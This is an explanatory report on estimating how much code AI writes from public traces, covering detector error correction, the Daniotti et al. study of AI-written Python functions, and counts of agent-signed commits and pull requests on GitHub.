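# Reading AI progress and diffusion from public traces: code, papers, model downloads and job postings

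## What public traces can measure, and how to test them

A digital trace is a public record that people or machines leave as a by-product of some other activity. A programmer who fixes a bug leaves a dated entry in the program's history, and a company that is hiring leaves a job advertisement. Analysts count such records to follow artificial intelligence from outside the companies that build it. They mostly count changes to software code, scientific papers, downloads of AI models, and job postings.

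Most of the code records come from GitHub, the biggest website for storing and sharing software. In GitHub's glossary, a repository is roughly a project's folder, holding all the files and the history of each. A commit is a recorded change to one or more files, with a note of who made it and when; it may alter one line or thousands. A push sends commits from a programmer's computer to the website. A pull request proposes a set of changes, which the project's collaborators accept (merge) or reject. Coding agents, AI systems that take an instruction in ordinary language and write and submit the code, now take all of these actions too.

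A preprint is a research paper that its authors post online before peer review. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and the sites that host these models count the downloads. Job postings list the skills employers want, so an analyst can count how many include AI skills.

### Why analysts count traces

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a guide to errors in research based on digital traces, notes that traces cost less than surveys, come in larger samples and capture reactions to events almost at once. People also behave more naturally when no interviewer is questioning them.

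Some reasons to use public traces are specific to AI. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who is using AI to code?* that surveys often cover a single country and that people misreport their own use. Experiments usually record whether somebody had access to an AI tool, not how much they used it. Public commit histories avoid these problems. They also go back years, and no AI company has to agree to release them.

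The drawback is that nobody designed the record to answer the researcher's question. Unlike a survey researcher, who decides what to ask, a trace researcher has to use whatever the platform stored and argue that it bears on the question.

### Capability, diffusion and expertise

Discussions of AI progress tend to conflate three things. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it in practice. Diffusion is the spread of AI use across people, firms and countries. Expertise is the supply of people who can build, study or use AI systems well.

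In the coding study, heavier use of AI did not indicate greater capability or skill. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote about 30% of new Python functions (self-contained blocks of code in the Python programming language) from contributors in the United States and about 12% of those from contributors in China. This gap is not evidence that AI was more capable in the United States. Among US contributors, people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their functions, and the most experienced used it for 28%. But in the final version, published in *Science* (2026), the gains in output went to experienced developers, while early-career developers "showed no significant benefits", according to a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, the institute behind the study. Using the share of AI-written code to measure skill with AI would therefore have ranked the two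 groups in the wrong order.

Traces can also miss capability altogether. A model a company keeps private has no downloads and may leave no visible commits, however good it is.

### Four tests for a trace

Four questions catch most of the ways in which a trace can mislead:

1. Does it measure the thing meant?
2. Whom does it miss?
3. Does its meaning stay constant over time?
4. What does it cost to fake?

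Sen and colleagues cover meaning, coverage and drift by adapting the checklist that statisticians use for surveys. The difficulty of faking a trace needs separate treatment, because survey respondents seldom stand to gain or lose money from their answers.

Their running example for meaning is presidential approval. A researcher might count friendly posts about a president as approval, but some of those posts are about his private life, not how he does the job. Keyword searches add other errors. A search for "Trump" also returns posts about playing a trump card, and a search of job postings for "alignment" would return jobs for car mechanics as well as AI safety researchers. Code counts have a similar problem. GitHub's annual activity report, Octoverse, reported 34.3 billion commits in the year to 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) observes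 that the figures measure activity on the platform, not whether the resulting software is any good. Drawing conclusions about productivity from commits requires further argument and usually more data.

Coverage is a large problem for code. Private repositories hold around 82% of the source code on GitHub, according to heise online's *GitHub: "Generative AI is now the standard"*, and outsiders cannot see any of it. GitHub's own totals generally include private work, but outsiders cannot check them. Daniotti and colleagues warn that many programmers in China use a rival platform, Gitee, so part of the gap between 30% and 12% may reflect who was in the sample. Samples can also include accounts that don't belong, and Sen and colleagues list bots among those that can be mistaken for people. In 2019 that was mostly a data-cleaning problem, but bots are what researchers studying coding agents want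 to measure.

Meaning can drift because the platform changes or because its users do. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* shows a steep rise in developers in Syria from late 2025, which coincides with GitHub opening more of its functions to the country after sanctions eased. Some Syrians may have taken up programming that winter, but the rise on the chart would have appeared without them. Definitions move as well. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses "pushes" and "commits" for the same figure of 986 million. A year later the company's count of commits for roughly the same period was 12.9 billion, as Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Someone who set the new total of 34.3 billion against the old 986 million would see activity multiply by 35. Like for like, it grew by a factor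 of about 2.7. (For pushes, GitHub recalculated the earlier years with matching definitions.)

Changes in user behavior are harder to notice. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches, is the standard cautionary example. Coding agents are now changing what a commit count measures. Among repositories created in the latest Octoverse year, those with a file of instructions for an AI agent averaged eight times as many commits as those without. GitHub does not claim that the file causes the difference, and busy projects may be more likely to have one. Still, a commit that takes a person an afternoon counts the same as one that takes an agent two minutes, and the mix of the two is changing month by month.

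The remaining problem is faking, to which Goodhart's law applies. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in *Improving Ratings*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that such a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

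It therefore matters a great deal how much effort it takes to fake a record. A GitHub star, which users give to bookmark a project or show appreciation, takes one click, and sellers offer stars in bulk. A download takes one automated request. A job posting takes somewhat more effort, and a paper that survives peer review used to take months of work. AI reduces the effort for some of these, for honest and dishonest users alike, so a trace can lose its meaning even without fraud.

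### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Many traces carry no label. A Python function looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so analysts train a detector on examples of both and let it sort the rest. Every detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its hit rate is the fraction of AI-written items that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the fraction of human-written items that it flags wrongly. The share it flags overall is then:

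observed share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

A detector might catch 95% of AI-written items and wrongly flag 5% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 30% of all items, the detector would flag 28.5% correctly and another 3.5% by mistake, for a total of 32%, which is close enough for most purposes. If AI wrote 2%, it would flag 1.9% correctly and 4.9% by mistake, for a total of 6.8%, more than three times the true share.

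| True share | Share flagged | Part of the flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | all |
| 2% | 6.8% | 72% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 30% | 32% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 77% | 1% |

Raw detector readings therefore exaggerate early adoption, which makes them understate growth. If true adoption rises fifteenfold, from 2% to 30%, the detector's reading rises less than fivefold, from 6.8% to 32%.

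The remedy is to solve the equation for the unknown:

true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the 6.8% reading, this gives (6.8 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), or 2%. Daniotti and colleagues apply this correction to AI-written code. Epidemiologists have used it for medical tests since 1978 and call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for a hit rate of 94.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1% lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated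 from just 32 people known not to have the virus, one of whom tested positive.

Error rates must also be the same on the new data as on the test examples, as Edwards and colleagues stress. If the false-alarm rate on the new material is 6.8% rather than 5%, the earlier reading of 6.8% means there is no AI use at all. If it is 3%, the true share is about 4%. With a reading of 32%, the same two changes only move the estimated true share between 29% and 32%. High readings are more vulnerable to changes in the hit rate. If newer AI models write code that looks more human and the hit rate falls from 95% to 70%, a true share of 30% produces a reading of 24.5%, and an analyst who still corrects with the old rate will report about 22%. The main weakness of these estimates therefore shifts from false alarms in the early years of AI coding to misses in later years.

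### Floors and denominators

Some analysts avoid guessing by counting only declared AI use, where a person or tool has marked the record, for instance by naming the agent as a co-author of a commit. If the marks are honest, false alarms are close to zero and the formula reduces to true share × hit rate. The result is a lower bound on AI use, and it is hard to correct because nobody knows what fraction of AI work is marked. The count can also rise without any change in use. For example, it would double if a popular tool began to sign its work by default and this raised the marked fraction from 40% to 80%.

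GitHub's headline figure for 2026 is a lower bound of this kind. In September, more than 40% of pull requests started with a first draft from a detectable agent, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests, about six times the March number. These figures imply about 18 million agent-drafted pull requests in March, out of about 108 million in all, and a September total of at most 275 million. Pull requests with no detected agent therefore rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million in six months. People may have opened the extra ones, perhaps with AI help that stopped short of a full draft. Agents may also have opened many of them without leaving a mark, and the published figures don't show how many came from each.

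A share depends on its denominator, which could be the total number of pull requests, commits, functions, lines of code or repositories. An agent that opens many small pull requests will account for a larger share of pull requests than of lines. The public share of GitHub also depends on the unit. GitHub's *Octoverse* for 2025 counted 63% of repositories as public, yet 82% of the code is private. Both figures can be true because one counts repositories and the other counts code.

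This can matter far more than the quality of the detector. In the worked example, detector error turned a true 30% into 32%. Suppose an analyst with a flawless detector finds that AI wrote 30% of public code, but wants the share of all code, 82% of which is private. The overall share would be about 14% if AI wrote 10% of private code, and about 46% if it wrote 50%.

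## Detecting AI-written code in 30 million GitHub commits

Daniotti and colleagues ran their classifier, which labels functions as human-written or AI-written, on public Python code on GitHub from 2019 through 2024. The reliability of their estimates depends mostly on how accurate the classifier is.

### Building the classifier

The researchers gathered the Python commits of 100,097 GitHub users in the United States, plus those of 2,000 randomly drawn developers per year in each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia. This yielded about 31 million commits, from which they extracted 5 million functions. They kept a function only if a commit had changed more than 80% of its lines, so small AI repairs to existing functions aren't counted.

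Training the classifier required functions whose authorship was known. Age is the best guarantee that a human wrote a function, so the human examples include functions from 2018, before any capable code-writing model existed. But programming style changes over the years, and a classifier trained only on 2018 code might mistake newer human habits for AI. The training set therefore also includes functions for 2022 and 2024 from the HumanEval datasets, which are collections of programming problems with solutions that researchers use to test models. The human half of the training set contains about 4,000 functions.

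For the AI half, they passed each human function through two language models in turn. The first described the function in English, including its inputs and outputs. The second saw only this description and wrote a new function to match. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. Because each human function had an AI-written version that did the same job, the classifier had to rely on how the code was written rather than on which tasks people give to AI. Using two models also kept the AI version from following the original too closely.

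The researchers then used GraphCodeBERT, an existing language model for code, to convert each function into a vector (a long list of numbers). The vector reflects the function's words and symbols, its comments, and a graph of how values pass from one variable to another. The researchers added a final layer that converts the vector into a probability that AI wrote the function, then trained the whole network on 80% of their examples.

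They tested the classifier on the remaining 20% and report an AUC of 0.96 and an average true-positive rate of 0.95. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen AI-written function than to a randomly chosen human-written one, so guessing would score 0.5. They then applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to the share of flagged functions.

### Does it work outside the test set?

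These scores come from test functions that the authors produced with the same method and models as the training functions. Programmers use many other models and edit the output.

The authors also tested the classifier on code from models that appeared after their data collection, and on code from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The classifier still recognized AI code, with somewhat lower accuracy, and retraining it on the newer models' code improved the results. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the archive of replication files, has scores for the newer models Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3. The WildChat code came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the generation of models the classifier had trained on, so the archive has no test of newer models in real use.

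Other work on detectors suggests that the missing test matters. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled two million code samples from 77 models in nine programming languages for *AICD Bench* and concluded that detectors remain far below practical usability. The detectors did worst on languages or types of software missing from their training data, and on code that a person and a model had written together. Daniotti and colleagues avoid the language problem because they trained and measured on Python. They also estimate an average, which tolerates more error than judging one student's homework, as long as the error rates are known. Joint authorship is harder to handle, because if a model drafts a function and a person rewrites half of it, neither label is right. The 29% contains an unknown number of such cases.

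Two other studies show that this kind of measurement can be badly wrong. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an existing detector on eight well-known projects with its default settings. It flagged 82% of the code in one project, go-github, in October 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. By October 2025 that share had fallen to 70%, and half of the eight projects showed a decline. Ji and colleagues warn against concluding that AI use was near its peak before most programmers had tried it. They suspect that repetitive code causes false positives, and that code from newer models may be harder to detect because it is more like human code.

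*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined several detectors and applied them to the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. On a test set that was half human and half AI, the combined detector was right 71.8% of the time. The reported precision and hit rate imply that it flagged about 29% of human-written files, so it would show about 29% AI code even if nobody used AI. For the real projects, the paper reports shares from 25% for Java to 45% for TypeScript and interprets them as adoption. The standard correction for detector error lowers TypeScript to about 39% and puts Java below zero. The paper's series for languages such as C and Java also peaks in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and then falls.

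### The rise from 2022 to 2024

The series from Daniotti and colleagues looks much more like a record of AI use. In the United States, the share was about 5% in 2022 and reached 29% in the last quarter of 2024. It rose in steps that coincide with the preview of GitHub Copilot (a tool that suggests code as the programmer types), the launch of ChatGPT, and the release of GPT-4 and other models from that period. This timing is probably the best evidence that the classifier detects AI-written code, because gradual changes in human style would not explain jumps in those particular months.

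Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* lists the shares for the other five countries:

| Country | AI-written share of new Python functions, end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 29% |
| France | 24% |
| Germany | 23% |
| India | 20% |
| Russia | 15% |
| China | 12% |

India adopted AI coding late but caught up quickly from 2023 onward, while the American lead shrank. Within the United States, the study found no difference in adoption between men and women, with gender inferred from first names.

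Daniotti and colleagues also point out that 29% is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have claimed for their own code. This is only mild support for the estimate. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that Microsoft's figure was 20–30% for some projects in April 2025. A company may also count lines where the study counts functions, and outsiders can't check its method.

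### From AI use to output

The study's other headline result is that AI raised developers' output by 3.6%. Here output means the number of commits a developer makes in a quarter. The authors estimated each developer's AI share over time from a moving average of eight functions, and then fitted this equation:

log(commits + 1) = β × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect + error

The developer effect accounts for whatever stays constant about a person, such as talent or a habit of committing often. The quarter effect accounts for whatever changes for everyone at once, such as a holiday season. The coefficient β then measures how much more a developer commits than is usual for them in quarters when they use AI more than usual.

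Moving from no AI use to the American average of 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits, which implies a β of about 0.12. For someone who makes 40 commits a quarter, that is one or two extra.

This design rules out many rival explanations, but not those that change over time for an individual developer. A developer who starts a new project may use AI for the routine parts and also commit a lot that quarter because the project is new. The estimated effect of AI would then include those extra commits. The authors write in the abstract that output "consequently increased", which is a stronger claim than the comparison can support. In the results, they mostly use the safer wording that AI use is "associated with" higher output.

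The authors tested for one possible artifact, that the classifier mistakes the style of busy programmers for AI. Nearly everything it flagged before 2022 must have been a false alarm, so if it made this mistake, those flags would also have predicted higher output. The authors found no statistically significant link in those years, although one result was borderline.

Measurement noise has the opposite effect. Eight functions are a small sample, so even with a perfect classifier, the estimate for a developer whose true share is 29% would typically be off by about 16 percentage points. Random error in the explanatory variable pulls β toward zero, and the authors' estimates did grow when they averaged over more functions. They therefore regard 3.6% as conservative. Experiments that give some programmers access to AI tools tend to find larger gains. The authors scaled a set of these results to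 a 29% adoption rate and got gains of 6.0% to 15.7%, though most of the experiments measured how fast people finished tasks.

The paper estimates that the United States spends $637 billion to $1.06 trillion a year on wages for programming work, so a 3.6% gain would be worth $23–38 billion a year. This also assumes that an extra commit is as valuable as any other and that public Python is typical of all code. If the gains were confined to Python, the total would be $4–6 billion.

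### Why only experienced developers gained

The whole effect came from senior developers, for whom 29% AI use was associated with 6.2% more commits. The effect was not statistically significant for early-career developers. Developers at the average level of AI use also tried 2.7% more new combinations of software libraries, the ready-made packages that programmers build on, and this gain was again concentrated among senior developers.

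The authors suggest that experienced people understand AI-written code faster and are better at spotting its mistakes. They also cite a study in which access to AI let senior developers spend less time coordinating others and more time coding. Both explanations are plausible, but commit counts cannot confirm either.

The result for beginners also calls for caution. Experience is measured in years since a person's first activity on GitHub, so an engineer with two decades in private companies who opened an account in 2023 counts as a newcomer. An effect that is not statistically significant may still exist. Beginners might also benefit in ways that commits don't show, such as writing better code or finishing the same work sooner. The authors leave code quality to future research.

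### What changed between preprint and publication

Daniotti and colleagues posted a first version in June 2025 and published the final one in the 19 February 2026 issue of *Science*. Several numbers changed between the two versions.

| | Preprint, June 2025 | *Science*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 80 million | over 30 million |
| Developers | 200,000 | 160,097 |
| US share, end of 2024 | 30.1% | 29% |
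| Share among newest GitHub users | 41% | 37% |
| Share among most experienced users | 28% | 27% |
| Rise in quarterly commits | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Between the two versions of the study, the dataset shrank by more than half but the American share barely changed, which is reassuring about the share. The estimated effect on output rose by half, which suggests that it depends more on choices of sample and method and is less reliable than the adoption figure.

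Part of the fall in developers comes from leaving out 2018, which the preprint's data included. The published series starts in 2019. The sample outside the United States draws 2,000 people per year in each of five countries, so dropping one year removes 10,000. A revision before publication already had 30 million commits, but still had 170,000 developers.

### Who and what the sample leaves out

The 29% figure covers only Python functions in public code from the United States, so the institute's headline, that AI writes almost a third of new software code, is broader than the result. Python makes up about 17% of the code on GitHub, according to the estimate used in the study. The study has no data on other languages, where AI tools may be more or less useful.

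Location comes from what users write in their profiles. The resulting number of users per country closely matches counts based on internet addresses, which supports the totals but doesn't show that any particular profile is correct or current. Users who leave the location field blank are left out.

The estimate for China is the most doubtful, and the use of Gitee there could bias it in either direction. Chinese developers active on GitHub may be more likely to have a way around the blocks on ChatGPT, which would make 12% too high for the country as a whole, but developers on Gitee may rely on Chinese assistants that the study doesn't cover, which would make it too low.

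The classifier may also miss more AI-written code in China, because it was trained only on OpenAI models and may be worse at detecting code from Chinese ones. Suppose that it catches 95% of AI-written functions elsewhere but only 75% in China, with a false alarm rate of 5% in both. A true Chinese share of 15% would then be estimated at 12%. To explain the entire gap with the United States, however, the classifier would have to catch only about 42% of AI-written functions in China. That seems unlikely if its accuracy on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was only somewhat lower. The gap at the end of 2024 was probably real, but its size is uncertain, and it may have closed since. Johannes Wachs, a co-author, told the Complexity Science Hub that models such as DeepSeek, which became widely available after the data end, could narrow it quickly.

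### Extending the series to 2026

The abstract says that AI "currently" writes 29% of American Python functions, but the data stop in December 2024. Google's chief executive put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at more than a quarter in late 2024 and at 75% in 2026, as *Vibe Coding* recounts. Google's code is not public Python, so the 75% can't simply replace the 29%. But the two measures were close in 2024, and Google's has since roughly tripled, so the American Python share is very unlikely to have stayed at 29%.

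The replication archive already holds labeled functions and yearly estimates by country. To update the estimates, researchers would need newer commits, which are relatively easy to collect, and AI-written examples from current models, including coding agents that work across many files at once and revise their own code. The study's success with retraining suggests that this is feasible.

Recent code known to be human-written would be much harder to get. Researchers can't treat a 2026 date as evidence that a person wrote a function, and code from 2018 becomes less representative every year. Programmers who read AI code all day may also have started to write like it. Researchers could pay programmers to write code under observation, without AI, and measure the false-alarm rate on that code. They would also need a third category for code that people and models write together.

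The sampling would need to change too. The study selects developers by the location in their profiles, but some coding agents commit under their own bot accounts. Those commits can't be assigned to a country and would be left out of the sample, so the measured share could level off even as agents took over more of the work.

The series from Wang and colleagues stops in mid-2025, and the one from Ji and colleagues, which covers eight projects, stops in October 2025. Nobody appears to have published an extension of either into 2026. For that year, researchers have turned to traces that AI tools leave behind. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) uses them to cover 180 million repositories up to April 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) puts the traceable AI share of pull requests in its sample at 17.2% for the second quarter of 2026.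 That is lower than the 29% figure for functions, but it doesn't indicate a decline, because it counts pull requests and leaves out AI-written code that carries no mark.

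## Counting commits and pull requests that AI agents sign

Researchers can use a text search, without a classifier, to find commits that an AI tool has signed. The count is a lower bound on AI use. In 2026, three such counts put the AI share at under 1%, about 4% and over 40%. All three can be right, because they cover different projects, units and months.

### How AI involvement shows up in a commit

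Git, the program underlying GitHub, stores an author, a committer and a free-text message with every commit. The author wrote the change and the committer saved it to the project. Usually they are the same person. An AI tool can appear in these fields in several ways:

- as the author or committer, which is usual when an agent works by itself on a remote server
- in a line at the end of the message that begins "Co-authored-by:", which programmers also use to credit a colleague
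- in a line that begins "Assisted-by:", which names the tool without calling it an author
- in a phrase of the tool's own, such as a note that it generated the change

Pull requests contain further clues to an agent's involvement, such as the account that opened them. Some projects contain a file of instructions for agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file suggests that somebody planned to use an agent, but it doesn't show which changes, if any, an agent made.

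Whether a tool signs its work depends largely on its default settings. *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, a study by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, names Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent mode of GitHub's Copilot as two tools that add a co-author line automatically. Users can turn the line off in Claude Code's settings, and with any tool they can delete it before saving the commit or rewrite the message afterwards. Programmers can also commit the agent's edits themselves, and many do so out of habit, not to hide the AI. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that code completion tools, such as the original Copilot, leave far fewer traces than agents do.

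A count of signatures therefore partly reflects which tools sign. The software developer Andrew Nesbitt scanned a year of commits in thousands of important open-source projects. Claude Code made up 57% of the tool names he found, Copilot 28% and OpenAI's Codex 1.4%. Codex is a major rival of Claude Code and is unlikely to be almost absent from these projects, so its users probably sign less often.

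Signature counts can also be too high, though less often. Some "Assisted-by" lines in Nesbitt's data credited a person, such as the programmer Daniel Stenberg, so he accepted only lines that named a known AI tool or model. The GitHub address listed for an old JavaScript package called base now redirects to an unrelated blockchain project, which would have added 3,135 commits and 273 AI signatures to the data. Nesbitt caught this by checking the permanent ID that GitHub gives each repository. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a guide for researchers who search for such marks, warns that simple GitHub searches may return false positives.

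### Why the three counts differ

RedMonk examined fifteen widely used open-source projects, five each with small, medium and large groups of contributors. Only dozens of their roughly 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026 had an AI tool as author or co-author. Nesbitt searched for all four kinds of signature over the same six months, in 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. GitHub's figure comes from the 2026 Octoverse report and covers the whole site.

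| | RedMonk | Nesbitt | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Commits | Commits | Pull requests |
| Sample | 15 projects | 5,682 critical repositories | The whole site |
| Period | January–June 2026 | January–June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Sign of AI | Author or co-author | Those, plus "Assisted-by" lines and tools' own phrases | First draft by a detectable agent |
| AI share | Under 1% | 4.13% | Over 40% |

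Nesbitt first reproduced RedMonk's result. He then ran both sets of search rules on both samples, leaving out merge commits, which only join two lines of work:

| Sample | Commits | Author or co-author only | All four signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 projects | 17,323 | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| Critical repositories | 308,354 | 3.57% | 4.13% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of projects. Changing the sample adds about three percentage points, while the extra search rules add about half a point in either sample. RedMonk favored projects written in C, an old language common in operating systems and other basic software, and warns of this bias. Nesbitt's list includes many smaller, newer and company-run projects.

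The search rules still matter for individual projects. In go-git, a version of Git for the Go programming language, 269 of 731 commits over the year had a valid AI signature, but RedMonk's rules would have found only 12 of them. Even in RedMonk's own sample, the extra rules nearly doubled the number of signed commits found, from 94 to 182.

The gap between 4% and over 40% is harder to explain because several things differ at once. Timing explains part of it. In March, GitHub's share was 17% and Nesbitt's was just over 5%, a ratio of about three to one rather than ten to one.

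The share also depends on whether one counts commits or pull requests. aiworld.eu's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counts pull requests with an agent as co-author in about a million repositories that a security foundation considers critical. Their share rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, when the share of commits in Nesbitt's count was around 5%. Nesbitt's list of projects is much shorter, so we can't attribute the whole difference between 5% and 10% to the change of unit.

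GitHub also counts a pull request even if the project later rejects it, whereas Nesbitt counts only changes that reached a project's main branch, so popular projects may get many AI-written proposals that never appear in his data. RedMonk's analysis reports complaints from maintainers, the people who run such projects, and suggests that poor AI contributions would overrun the code if maintainers didn't keep them out. But aiworld.eu found that the share of rejected pull requests had fallen as agents spread.

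The remaining difference probably has to do with where people use agents. GitHub's total includes private company code, student exercises and brand-new projects. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) found adoption more than twice as high in a sample of new projects as its predecessor, *Agentic Much?*, had found on GitHub generally. The newer study covers only projects with at least 10 stars, so it leaves out most throwaway experiments, where agents may be even more common.

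GitHub may also detect more because, as the host, it can see which application opened a pull request, even if the text never mentions AI. It also has a commercial interest in the 40% figure, though that doesn't make the figure wrong. It released the figure on the same day as a new product, Copilot Fusion (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*).

### A tenfold rise, mostly in a few projects

In Nesbitt's sample, the share of commits signed by AI agents rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The share rose fastest in the winter, passing 3% in February and 5% in March, then stayed between 4.58% and 5.32%. Over the twelve months, agents signed 17,279 of 589,798 commits, or 2.93%.

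Nearly all of the increase came from commits in which people credited an AI assistant, which rose from 0.08% to 4.92% of the total. Commits with an agent as the author began at 0.40%, peaked at 1.33% and ended at 0.41%. Projects seem to have tried autonomous agents for short periods. The Python tool isort, for example, had 49 agent-authored commits in March and none afterwards.

Claude Code alone caused the jump in February and March. Commits with its co-author line rose from 97 in December to 325 in January, 753 in February and 2,037 in March. Anthropic released two new models in February, and Nesbitt notes that March was the first full month with both. Wider use is a more likely cause of the rise than new labeling, because Claude Code was already signing commits in December and the number of repositories with its signature grew from 39 to 190. RedMonk warns that its own data cannot separate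 the two.

GitHub's share of agent-drafted pull requests more than doubled between March and September, while Nesbitt's share of commits barely changed between March and July, when his data end. EconoTimes reports that activity on GitHub picked up around June, which GitHub attributes to better models, more agent tools and the spread of agents that run in the cloud, without singling out any of them. Most of this growth may have happened outside the critical projects. It may also have come through tools that GitHub can detect but that leave no signature in the commit.

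Adoption is uneven, which the averages don't show. Ten repositories supplied 40.8% of the signed commits Nesbitt found and a hundred supplied 84.9%, while the typical active repository had none.

NuGet, the package collection for Microsoft's .NET programming platform, shows how one organization can dominate a result. Its repositories had a signed share of 6.84%, the highest of the nine large package collections in the data. Repositories belonging to Microsoft and its product teams supplied 2,716 of the 2,842 signed commits, so the high share is weak evidence that .NET programmers in general are especially keen on AI. Without those repositories, the share is 0.88%, lower than the 1.60% for Maven, a collection of Java packages that had ranked last.

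More than half of the agent-authored commits in Nesbitt's sample come from Microsoft's .NET repositories. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes the Copilot agent, so the line for autonomous agents largely reflects Microsoft's use of its own product.

### Estimating the projects that don't sign

Counting repositories instead of commits gives a much higher figure. In July 2026, 15.4% of the active repositories in Nesbitt's data had at least one signed commit, up from 2.4% in August 2025. Other studies that count projects report similar or higher shares for an earlier date. *Promises, Perils* found traces of agents in 15–19% of GitHub projects by mid-October 2025, and *Agentic Much?* estimated 22–29% from 128,018 projects. A single signed commit is enough to include a project in these figures, so they indicate how many projects have tried an agent but are a poor measure of how much code agents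 write.

Instruction files offer a way to estimate how many projects use agents without signing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same reasoning works for two kinds of trace. Over the year, 687 of Nesbitt's repositories had a signed commit, 353 had an instruction file, and 228 had both. Signatures therefore caught 228 of the 353 repositories with an instruction file, or about 65%. If they caught the same fraction of all repositories that use agents, the total is:

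687 × 353 ÷ 228 ≈ 1,060 repositories

This is about 30% of the 3,533 repositories that had any commits that year, compared with the 19% that had a signature. The method assumes that having an instruction file makes a project no more or less likely to sign. Projects that are open about using AI probably do both, which would make 30% too low. Instruction files that were never used would make it too high.

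The estimate applies only to projects. The hidden share of commits could be much larger, because a project with at least one signed commit may still have mostly unsigned AI-assisted commits.

### What GitHub's totals include

In the year to 30 September 2026, GitHub recorded 17.9 billion pushes. In September it recorded 7.38 billion commits, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes.

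Successive editions of GitHub's Octoverse report count different things. The 2025 edition covered September to August, included only public activity unless otherwise noted, and excluded the bots GitHub could identify. The 2026 edition covers October to September and generally includes private repositories. The 2025 edition's figure of 986 million "commits" is almost certainly a count of pushes, because it equals twelve times the edition's monthly average of 82.19 million pushes.

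This largely explains how the total for 2025 could later become 12.9 billion, thirteen times the original number. Public repositories received about 18.5% of contributions in 2025. If pushes were split in the same way, adding private ones would multiply the total by about 5.4. That leaves a factor of 2.4, most of which could come from counting commits instead of pushes, since there were about 1.9 commits per push in 2026. Bots that GitHub had previously filtered out might account for some of the rest.

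The old figure misled people before it was revised. In April 2026, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that there had been 1 billion commits in 2025 and that the site was now getting 275 million a week, a pace of 14 billion a year. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) took its headline from this comparison. The revised total for 2025 averages 248 million commits a week. If Daigle's weekly figure was counted the same way, activity in early April was about 11% above the 2025 average.

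The monthly figures for 2026 don't fit together either. In August, GitHub said that monthly commits had grown from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. Even if every month from October to April had 1.4 billion, May, June and July each had 2.9 billion, and August matched September's 7.38 billion, the year would total only 33.3 billion, short of the published 34.3 billion. Those assumptions are generous because commits were rising, and a more realistic path would fall short by several billion more. The August statement and the annual report probably use different definitions, so a growth rate calculated from one to the other would be unreliable.

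The series for merged pull requests is more consistent. The 2025 edition gave 402.7 million for 2024 and 518.7 million for 2025, and the total for 2026 was 1.3 billion. Rojas also gives 402 million for two years earlier, so GitHub may not have revised this series. The 2026 total is 2.5 times the 2025 total, close to the like-for-like growth in commits over the same period. If the older figures had left out private pull requests and the new one included them, the increase should have been much bigger.

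Signed commits are still a small part of this traffic. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million public commits and pull requests to agents as of 1 December 2026, up from 136.1 million in its 28 August edition. If the index is cumulative and its coverage didn't change, agents added about 28 million signed items a month. If the public share of commits was still 18.5% in September, about 1.4 billion of GitHub's 7.38 billion commits that month would be public, and signed work would equal around 2% of them. Early in the year, the research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that Claude Code alone accounted for 4% of public commits. A share this small is hard to reconcile with agents drafting over 40% of pull requests, unless most agent work is private or unsigned, or GitHub's total includes many commits that public searches don't reach.

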